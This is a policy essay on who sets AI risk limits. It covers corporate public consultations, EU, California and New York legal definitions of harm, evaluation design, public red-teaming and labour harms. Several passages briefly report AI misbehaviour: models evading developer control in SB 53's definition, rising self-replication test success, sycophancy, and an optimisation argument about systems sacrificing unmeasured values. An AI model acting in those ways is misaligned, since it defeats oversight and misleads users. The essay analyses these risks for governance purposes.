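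The same year, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways, such as online deliberation, for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions. It later set up a team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it published a larger exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked chatbot answers to the same requests. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that the two mostly agreed, and changed some passages of the Spec where they did not.

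In 2026, Anthropic published the results of interviews in which its chatbot, Claude, asked about 81,000 users what they hoped for and feared from AI. The interviews came closer to the subject of risk, but Claude's users cannot speak for people who avoid it or lose work because of it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October around five values, including human agency and minimising harm.

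None of the consultations asked participants to set a risk tolerance. A rule that a chatbot should be honest, or should respect disabled people, doesn't help a developer decide what chance of a major cyberattack would justify withholding a model. Even the Collective Intelligence Project's separate exercise on AI risks covered which ones to prioritise, not how much risk is acceptable.

### Is it participation-washing?

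Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of participation-washing in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first presented in 2020. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for an AI system participate in its design through work, often without recognition or much pay. People who answer a company's survey are consulted, but the company controls the questions and the outcome. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected gain some power. A company engages in participation-washing when it presents work or consultation as justice.

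In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly warned that companies could co-opt participation and that it could not solve every problem, though they thought it could improve AI and give communities more control over the technology. Several of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

By that standard, the developers' exercises were consultations. The 2023 vote led to a new principle, and the 2025 rankings changed the Model Spec. Both companies also published their methods, and OpenAI said openly that its 2023 grants did not bind it to anything, so it would be unfair to call the exercises a sham. But the companies chose the subject, selected which results to adopt and could have ignored all of them, so participants did not get beyond the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. It would be participation-washing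 to cite any of these exercises as evidence that the public had approved a company's risk limits.

Developers can reply that risk limits are poorly suited to public consultation because discussing a model's weaknesses in detail could help attackers, the evidence is technical, and a release decision may be too urgent for months of meetings. These are good reasons to keep some test results confidential and to leave particular releases to specialists. They are weaker reasons to exclude the public from setting the limit itself, since people can judge how much harm is acceptable without knowing the technical details. A company or an independent citizens' assembly could consult them on the limit well before any release.

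## How do laws and regulators define AI risk, and whom must they hear?

A legislature can take some of these choices away from developers by writing a definition of harm into law, but whoever drafts the definition then decides which harms count. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents on safe AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force, covered ordinary uses of AI and counted discrimination as a harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote, covered incidents that would kill many people or cause enormous financial damage. A hiring system that rejected women could have counted as safe under the bill but unsafe under the Blueprint.

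### What the European Union counts as a risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* lists dozens of definitions but does not define harm. The Act indicates what counts as harm through its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models and its list of high-risk uses.

For general-purpose models, the central term is systemic risk. Such a risk must meet three conditions:

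- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

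Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists risks such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and damage to democratic processes or "public and economic security". Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties.

The European Union's high-risk rules depend mainly on what an AI system is for. In employment, they cover hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and the allocation of tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits. *Recital 57* explains that these uses are high-risk because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights. The European Commission's guide for companies, *Employment*, describes an online tutoring platform whose AI system scores tutors, suspends those who stay below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes their accounts if low ratings persist. The system is high-risk because it can end a tutor's work. A chatbot that replaced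 every tutor by teaching the same lessons would not be high-risk under the employment rules, because it would not judge or manage the tutors.

The Commission, the EU's executive, can add uses to the list. Article 7 of the Act sets out 11 criteria it must consider. One is imbalance of power, or how far the people at risk are in a weak position relative to whoever uses the system, for instance because of their status, knowledge or economic circumstances. Others are whether people can reverse the outcome and whether existing law gives them a remedy. The Commission can only add a use that belongs to one of the eight areas already on the list and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the existing entries do.

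### What American states count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines by the size of a disaster and by how it happens. A model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

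- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered only weapons and conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

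California's two thresholds imply $20 million per death or serious injury, and New York's original pair implied $10 million.

The US government's main guide to AI risk is much broader, but it is voluntary for companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework covers harm to a person's "economic opportunity", as well as to rights, safety, communities and the environment.

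### Two million clerks

Polls show that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so mass unemployment is a fair test of these definitions. Suppose AI agents replace two million clerical workers over two years. The agents process invoices accurately, and nobody breaks the law. Each worker loses a job that paid $30,000 a year, so together they lose $60 billion a year in pay.

| Definition | Does the harm count? | Where it falls out, or why it stays in |
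|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk | Perhaps | The effect on society is large, but the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models |
| EU high-risk use | No | The agents process invoices and do not select or manage workers |
| EU serious incident | No | The Act lists death or serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment |
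| California's catastrophic risk | No | Lost wages are not damage to property, there is no single incident, and the agents do none of the three listed things |
| New York's threshold, as passed in 2025 | No | The agents neither help to make a weapon nor do anything that would be criminal in a person |
| NIST's framework | Yes | The clerks lose economic opportunity, but no company has to follow the framework |

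Among the binding rules, the EU's definition of systemic risk comes closest to covering the clerks, but the word "specific" could exclude them. If older and cheaper models can also process invoices, a developer can argue that its newest model did not create the risk. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be "net new" allows much the same argument.

The Commission might instead try to add clerical automation to the high-risk list. Employment is already one of the eight areas, and clerks are in a weak position relative to their employer. But the Commission would have to show a threat to the clerks' health, safety or fundamental rights, and losing an income does not automatically count as such a threat. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, could still block the addition.

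The lost pay is 60 times California's dollar threshold but still does not count. Legislators can reasonably defend such a narrow definition by pointing to the same measurement problem that lies behind OpenAI's tests. A court can establish whether a model helped to make a weapon, but would find it harder to establish how much of the clerks' unemployment the model caused. Employment law, taxes and welfare can also deal with job losses whatever their cause. These are good reasons not to penalise developers for every redundancy, but a legislature could still require them to estimate the effect on jobs and publish the result.

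### Notice, consultation and complaint

Some organisations must assess a high-risk AI system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they face. It must also describe its plans for human oversight and for responding to harm, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to a regulator.

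The organisation does not have to consult any of the groups it identifies. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, it "could involve" their representatives, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A welfare office that used AI to decide benefit claims would have to make the assessment, and might list its displaced clerks as well as the claimants. A company whose AI agents only processed invoices would not have to make one.

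Under the Act, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A union would therefore receive notice of a tool that scored its members. The Act would not require notice of a tool that replaced them, although employment law might require notice of the redundancies.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed these duties for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect six days before the duties would have begun. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. An organisation may also now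 reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its rights assessment. This avoids duplicated work, but an assessment written to protect personal data is unlikely to cover effects that have nothing to do with data.

Anyone who thinks someone has broken the EU's AI Act can complain to a national regulator. But the Act gives a specific right to complain about the developer of a general-purpose model only to companies that build on that model. People affected by these models may also have little influence over which ones get the closest attention. In a recital on the thresholds for identifying those models, the European Union calls on the Commission's AI Office to engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. An affected person's best chance of being heard there is through a civil society group.

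California gives the public a smaller role. Under SB 53, anyone can report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects developers' employees who report a catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Each year, a state department must consider stakeholders' input and recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The law lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies as examples of stakeholders, but not unions or affected communities.

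NIST's framework contains the clearest request for outside opinions. Under it, organisations should collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. When measuring risks, they should consult users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The organisation sets that tolerance, so a company that is comfortable with a risk can decide it doesn't need to consult the people exposed to it.

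### How the EU's Code of Practice took shape

The AI Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. About 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, other companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders.

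Most participants attended large online meetings and commented in writing on drafts of the Code. Developers of general-purpose models could do both, and the Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. It had a practical reason to, since these companies would have to carry out the Code and knew things about their models that nobody else did. People who might lose work because of the models also knew things that the developers didn't, but they had no workshops of their own. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, criticised the arrangement as giving developers privileged access.

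The list of risks narrowed during drafting. The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, developers had to assess only four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider.

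The order of events does not prove that developers caused the change. Discrimination often arises in particular uses, such as hiring, and the Act's high-risk rules already cover many of those uses. The change still mattered because developers had more discretion over risks on the second list.

The final Code kept the same four mandatory risks. It also requires developers to look for others, and its examples include risks to economic security and from the concentration of power. Developers that follow the Code must therefore consider economic harm, but they are also the first to judge whether that harm amounts to a systemic risk.

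Developers also kept control over how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues quote a passage from the second draft of the Code that would have developers state when inadequate safeguards would stop them from developing or releasing a model. Under the final Code, each developer still defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge those criteria, which gives a public authority more power than it has over a purely voluntary framework. Since the Omnibus, the Commission also decides whether the Code itself is adequate. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of national representatives, but has no similar duty to consider the opinions of unions or the public.

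### Auditors and the White House accord

Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed a larger role for outside checkers. One of them, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. It would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the idea. Independent certification could catch dangers that a developer missed, but the legal defence would have made it harder for an injured person to win in court.

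AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and would have let the public report misconduct by auditors. It would not have given the public a say in what auditors looked for.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. An external auditor could still improve safety by checking whether a company follows its own controls. But because the accord is unenforceable, it gives a clerk, a customer or a union no legal right to see an audit or dispute the controls. Trump, who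 had recently rejected AI guardrails, was the only signatory who answered to voters.

### Do elected legislatures already speak for the public?

Voters choose the legislators who write these laws and can replace them. A legislature can also weigh safety against jobs, growth and the public's other priorities. It may have deliberately left job losses out of an AI law, in which case a consultation that added them back could let a few hundred participants overrule legislators elected by millions.

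Legislatures also hear from organised groups before they vote. The Council of the EU (2026) lists the opinions that lawmakers received on the Omnibus, including one from the European Economic and Social Committee, where employers, unions and civil society groups have seats. Another came from the Committee of the Regions, which represents regional and local politicians. These opinions are advisory, but workers' representatives could use them to comment formally on the law that delayed the high-risk rules.

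Companies have had far more opportunities to make their case informally than civil society groups or academics. In *Byte by Byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These counts don't measure influence, and the EU went on to impose duties on general-purpose models that some companies had opposed. But officials who spend most of their meetings with industry will hear much more about the cost of a rule than about the harm it could prevent.

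Companies can also try to change who sits in the legislature. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. It chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The industry was divided, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the dispute was mostly among legislators, companies and policy specialists. Governor Gavin Newsom had helped prepare for SB 53 by asking a group under three academic and policy leaders to recommend an approach.

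Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, treats Americans' distrust of both the government and technology executives as a reason to let the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to put them into practice. Rose works at IBM and previously ran public engagement at Meta, so he has direct experience with such exercises but also reason to favor them. His main evidence is that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as it adopted digital participation. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, so participation may explain only part of the rise.

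Elections are the best grounds for saying that the public approved a law's text, but weaker grounds for saying that it approved the decisions legislators delegate. Voters in 2024 could not have known that the EU's first list of six systemic risks would shrink to four, or who would take part in that decision. A legislature could narrow this gap without giving up its authority, for example by requiring regulators to consult affected groups and explain publicly why they accepted or rejected what they heard.

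### Who should draw the red lines?

Many specialists think limits set from outside a company would reduce AI risk. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. One was "intolerable risk thresholds", red lines set by a third party. Crossing one would immediately halt a model's development or release. Between 51 and 78 percent of the experts agreed that the thresholds would effectively reduce risk, depending on which of four dangers they were considering, and 97 percent thought them technically feasible.

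Agreement was higher for other measures, at 70 to 91 percent for sharing reports of safety incidents and 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release. Respondents were judging whether each measure would work, not whether they wanted it, and they had to assume that it was required by law and overseen by competent regulators. Real regulators may lack the staff or political support to halt a leading company's model.

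The sample also came mostly from outside the industry. About 41 percent worked at universities and 40 percent at non-profit organisations, while only 8 percent, or six people, worked in industry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. A panel of developers might have been less enthusiastic, though developers also have a stake in the answer.

A third party could be a regulator, a standards body or a committee of scientists, none of which has to represent the public. The survey did not compare these with a citizens' panel. The four dangers it covered were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. An independent body could set a strict red line for each of these and still have no reason to consider the two million clerks.

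## Can public concerns be turned into tests of AI systems?

Evaluators can turn many public concerns into tests, but the tests usually cover only part of what worried people. This matters because OpenAI, for example, closely tracks a danger only if tests can measure it. Most Americans in ABC's poll saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, but nobody can detect that loss by examining a model alone.

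### A vote on what to test

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to let the public choose which risks evaluators should measure. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted online on what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The organisers matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily by politics, education or experience with AI.

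The organisers wrote 92 statements so that the first voters had something to choose from, and participants added 44 more. Voters saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred. Software then scored each statement by its wins and losses.

| Statement, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not rely on it too much | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
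| AI can check facts, detect hate speech and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| People do not become too attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 |
| AI is dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI runs wild without regulations | 20 |

Participants wrote all five of the top statements, which is good evidence for letting people add their own concerns instead of only ranking a list that specialists wrote.

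When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, public understanding and governance came first. Misuse was the highest-ranked type of risk, while social and economic effects, including lost jobs, came ninth. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any particular risk. But the organisers had asked how to make AI safe, which invites answers about rules and supervision. Asking what people feared might have produced a different order.

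The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This made sense for an exercise meant to produce tests, but the organisers were assuming that companies would keep building the systems.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and met six participants, whom the organisers had recruited from the first volunteers rather than by lottery. In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and said it had already discussed the problem in a document about GPT-4. It did not commit to a particular test or deadline. The organisers had told recruits that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies, but OpenAI's response did not identify any decision the vote had changed.

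### From a worry to a measurement

In a hypothetical test of whether people are losing the ability to decide for themselves, evaluators would have to define the concern, find something to count, design an experiment, set a limit and interpret the result. Each step would make the concern easier to measure but leave part of it out.

| Step | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | People lose the ability to decide for themselves | |
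| Defined construct | Users rely too much on a chatbot | Decisions that other people make about them with AI |
| Indicator | How often users give up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one | Dependence on good advice |
| Test | 200 volunteers each answer 20 questions in an hour | Skills that fade over years |
| Threshold | Users give up no more than 20 percent of those right answers | Groups that do much worse than average |
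| Interpretation | The chatbot "passed" | The limits of every earlier step |

The Collective Intelligence Project treated overreliance as a construct, meaning something a test is supposed to measure, and defined it as taking less part in decisions, accepting a chatbot's answers uncritically and neglecting other sources of information. It drew on the meeting with OpenAI, where one participant compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which had left people less able to find their own way. Another feared that governments would rely on AI to make decisions about people's lives: "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot." The definition fits the first participant's concern better than the second's. If an official rejects someone's benefit claim on a chatbot's advice, the claimant has lost control without relying on the chatbot.

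The organisers were partly interpreting the votes even when they named overreliance as the public's top concern. The winning statement covered both understanding AI and relying on it too much, so the votes cannot show which half people supported. Understanding ranked second of the 15 categories, while effects on people's thinking ranked twelfth. Many voters may have wanted a clear explanation of AI more than a test of their own dependence on it.

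The indicator is what evaluators count. In the invented test, volunteers first answer each question alone, then see the chatbot's advice and may change their answer. The chatbot gives wrong advice half the time. The overreliance rate is:

right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ all right answers followed by wrong advice

If volunteers start with 1,000 right answers and give up 300 of them after receiving wrong advice, the overreliance rate is 30 percent. Adding a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes cuts this to 200, or 20 percent, so the chatbot meets the threshold. But the warning also makes volunteers ignore good advice, so they use it to correct only 500 of 1,000 wrong answers, down from 700. The warning preserves 100 right answers but prevents 200 corrections, so volunteers make worse decisions overall even though the overreliance rate has improved.

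A larger problem is that the indicator never counts someone as overreliant if the chatbot they follow is always right, because the formula depends on cases where the chatbot gives wrong advice. That person may still have stopped deciding anything, which is close to what the second participant feared.

An hour-long experiment cannot show whether people lose a skill. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended long-term studies, which could assign some people to use AI and others to avoid it, then test everyone without it. But few people would avoid AI for years, and the chatbot being studied would have changed by the time the results came in.

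Evaluators then need to decide what rate is acceptable, which the experiment can't determine. If people gave up 25 percent of their right answers when a human adviser gave wrong advice, a chatbot with a rate of 20 percent would look better than the human but harmful compared with having no adviser. An average could also hide a much higher rate in one group, such as teenagers, as with the callers who had strong accents.

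Once a company has to pass a test, it has a reason to improve its score even if things the test omits get worse. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, recount a mathematical argument by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their argument, if a system optimises a score that covers only some of the things a person values, then under certain assumptions it will eventually sacrifice the rest and make that person much worse off. For example, a company with a fixed budget might move money from helping users practise their own judgement to lowering the overreliance rate.

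Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies when the things left out matter to different people. A group whose concern is missing from the score may end up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. This is a strong technical argument for consulting more people before choosing a test. But the proof assumes that the things people value are independent, and researchers at the workshop noted that the harm may not follow if improving one also improves another.

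### Testing people and institutions as well as models

A wider set of tests can cover some of what a single test misses. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes evaluating AI at three layers, using false information as an example. Capability evaluation tests the model alone for how likely it is to produce false statements. Human interaction evaluation studies people using the model, which can show whether they believe those statements. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as a change in how much people trust public media.

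Together, the three layers make up the kind of sociotechnical assessment that Lazar and Nelson called for. Tests of the model alone can give an early warning, but as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains, they are not sufficient evidence of harm in the real world. They can also miss harm. For instance, safety training can become less effective as a conversation goes on, so a chatbot that answers single questions safely may still answer unsafely later in a long conversation.

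Government evaluators have worked mostly on models. In 2024, the British and American government institutes jointly tested the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model in weapons-related science, cyberattacks and software engineering. Britain's AI Security Institute has since added more research on people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence among the areas the institute had tested over two years, along with cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

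The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates for tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself. These rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, although the institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

The institute's work on human influence comes closer to the concerns people raised in 2023. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by a trade body, larger models are more persuasive, and the changes that make a model more persuasive also tend to make it less accurate. But in real-world settings, AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet does. American voters had ranked preventing misinformation eighth of 136 statements, and the testing gave people some reason to worry less. The result may not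 hold for a model deliberately trained to mislead.

An AI Security Institute study published in April 2026 found that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, varied with how users phrased their messages. Sycophancy matters for people's ability to decide for themselves because a chatbot that agrees with a bad plan can make someone more confident in it without taking over the decision. An overreliance test that counts only changed answers would miss this added confidence.

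The AI Security Institute's evidence on wider effects is thinner. In a survey of 2,028 people for the institute, over a third said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The institute also studied an online community for users of CharacterAI, a companion app, and found many more negative posts when the service went down. Some users described symptoms of withdrawal, which is a reason to investigate dependence. But people also complain about outages of ordinary services such as email, and members of a fan community may be more attached to the app than most users.

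The institute now has a societal resilience team, which covers the effects of AI systems in wide use. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for outside research on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. In May 2026 it added a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Microsoft can provide expertise and data that the institute lacks, but it also sells AI products, so outsiders will need to know who chooses the research questions. The institute works at all three layers, but its most developed measurements are still of what models can do.

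### Tests that communities help to write

The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from asking people to rank concerns to helping them write tests. In 2025 it held six rounds of Global Dialogues, online discussions with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI* (2025). Participants considered trade-offs and other people's opinions before giving their own. Forty-seven percent said that talking to chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs, and 58 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The second figure could reflect a low opinion of local politicians, so it does not show that people would hand over their own decisions to AI.

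The organisation turns such findings into tests through Weval, a website where people without technical training can write questions for AI models and criteria for judging the answers. The organisation's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that developers cannot write tests for every place and purpose. For example, a domestic violence support network in Mexico needs to know whether a chatbot can sustain a sensitive conversation in Spanish, and a high score in mathematics does not show this.

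People outside the companies have shaped these tests in different ways:

- In the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would count as political bias in an AI model. They produced 107 criteria, with over 70 percent agreement across the political groups.
- In Sri Lanka, local civil society organisations helped to test chatbots on practical questions before the 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question supplied local details.
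- In India, a project called Samiksha paid workers to write and assess questions about health, farming, education and law. It produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human assessments.

The failures in Sri Lanka show how local knowledge can improve a test. An engineer in California might accept a fluent general answer about voting that a Sri Lankan voter would recognise as useless. The American exercise gave participants more influence over how the problem was defined. But a criterion that 70 percent support can still leave out what the other 30 percent regard as bias, and researchers at the Stanford workshop raised the same worry about choosing rules by consensus. Samiksha's workers supplied much of the content, but the organisers chose the four subjects. The project therefore resembles what Sloane and colleagues called participation as work, although here the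 work is openly paid.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that these evaluations influenced how companies adjusted and released models in 2025, and that Meta, Cohere and the British and American government institutes used findings from the Global Dialogues. It gives no before-and-after case that would let an outsider check these claims. It also works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose models it helps to evaluate. Those connections make the companies more likely to read the results, but they also give the organisation a reason to avoid offending its partners.

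Community-written tests share some weaknesses with other tests. The organisation warns that small changes in a question's wording or a model's settings can substantially change the score. Two communities may therefore get different results because they ran their tests differently, even if the model serves both equally well.

### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Security specialists have long used it on computer networks, and AI companies use it to find requests that make a model give harmful or false answers. In public red-teaming, people outside the company do some of the probing.

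In a prominent early event in August 2023, members of the public, including community college students, tried to make leading developers' language models fail at DEF CON, the world's largest annual computer security conference. The White House had announced the developers' participation that May. Experts had structured the tasks around categories of failure. Participants could discover failures that the experts had not imagined, but they worked largely within the experts' idea of what counted as a failure.

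Other organisers divided these roles differently. Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge that began in July 2023, asked volunteers to find requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures and to describe the harm in detail. Participants helped to judge the results, but the main purpose was to collect data for improving the systems. In the AI Democracy Projects of January 2024, experts led tests of how five language models answered questions about elections. Ordinary voters had less influence, but the experts could recognise plausible answers that got election rules wrong.

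An event the next month in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, gave more weight to the community's own interests. Black Tech Street and SeedAI had participants red-team AI and also try using it in areas of Black life. People could learn when to distrust a model even if its developer never fixed the failures they found. But one participant thought the event overwhelmed beginners, and a student who had joined a similar competition worried that companies would profit from participants' data while appearing to listen to them.

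The Collective Intelligence Project's community-written tests continue this work in a more regular form, because people can ask each new model the same questions. People who test a model outside an organised exercise take a bigger risk. In 2025, American law did not specifically protect good-faith testing of AI models, so a company could close testers' accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use.

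Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but finding no failures is weak evidence that none can happen. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 attempts find nothing. Across ten million similar conversations, that rate would produce 30,000 failures. Red-teamers also behave differently from ordinary users, so the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often a typical customer will encounter one.

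### Dangers that the public should not see

Some tests are unsuitable for public participation. A request that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent is dangerous to publish, and most visitors to a public event could not tell whether the explanation would work. Even if a thousand amateurs failed to get useful instructions, that would be weak evidence that a trained chemist would fail too. Specialists with secure facilities should run these tests, and only people who need the details should see them.

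The details of a test can stay secret even if the choice of hazard is public. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens could not be well informed about every question facing a modern government. The philosopher John Dewey accepted in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that inquiry is work for experts, but he thought the public needed only to judge what the experts' findings meant for shared concerns.

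A public panel could ask whether an AI model makes it easier to poison a town's water, and decide whether the test should assume the attacker has a chemistry degree. Specialists would then write and run the test in secret and report how much the model had helped. The AI Security Institute's self-replication results show that an evaluator can publish a success rate without publishing instructions. Researchers who find ordinary security flaws often tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix them.

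The public would still have to trust that the secret test was good. An independent specialist with access to the test could check its quality, if the developer did not choose the specialist. The Collective Intelligence Project proposed a similar compromise for misuse in 2023, in which companies would publish the total number of violations and work with outside experts, but withhold details that could help people evade the rules.

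However, public concerns should not be the only basis for choosing tests. In the 2023 vote, emotional attachment to chatbots was among the five lowest-ranked of the 136 concerns. By 2025, the same organisation was working with mental health professionals on tests for suicidal thoughts and psychotic symptoms, because reports of crises involving chatbots were increasing. Participants in 2023 had little experience of such crises, and a testing programme that strictly followed their ranking would have given these tests low priority.

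## How do workers and communities get jobs, workplace control and power treated as risks?

Tests before release can show which tasks an AI model can do, but not how many people employers will dismiss because of it, how closely employers will use software to monitor those who stay, or who will keep the savings. Workers have used strikes, contracts and labour law to force some employers to deal with these harms. People who live near data centres or label data for AI companies usually have much less leverage.

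### Four harms to measure

Displacement means people lose their jobs, or employers stop hiring, because AI does the work. Other workers keep their jobs but lose pay or status, for instance when they go from writing reports to correcting ones written by AI. Under automated management, software tracks workers, assigns their tasks or decides whom to discipline. Power becomes concentrated when fewer people control the income and decisions that everyone else depends on.

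| Harm | Possible indicator | Why a one-off test of the model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Jobs cut or left unfilled because of automation, by occupation | Employers decide whether to dismiss people, retrain them or expand |
| Lower pay or status | Pay per hour after expenses, counting unpaid waiting | Pay depends on contracts and on how many people compete for the work |
| Surveillance and automated management | Share of automated dismissals that a human reviewer overturns | An employer can use the same model to plan shifts or to score every worker in secret |
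| Concentration of power | Workers' share of national income | Power depends on who owns the systems and what other people can refuse |

*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. They worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Software that always found the fastest route could pass an accuracy test without changing workers' hours or pay. Unpaid waiting also lowers hourly pay. For example, a courier who makes €10 an hour while delivering but waits unpaid for 40 percent of the shift averages €6 an hour.

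The indicator for automated management is easy to misread. Reviewers would overturn no dismissals if the software never made a mistake, but also if they approved every dismissal without looking. An inspector would have to re-examine a sample of cases to tell which was happening.

Workers' share of national income can also mislead, because wages can rise while the share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent in the United States between 1987 and 2019, but estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as the share kept falling. For example, if automation raised a country's income per person from $100 to $130 while the workers' share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent, the amount going to workers would rise from $67.80 to about $76, and the amount going to owners from about $32 to $54. People who consider only pay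 would see an improvement, but those who also consider power might see the owners' larger share as a harm.

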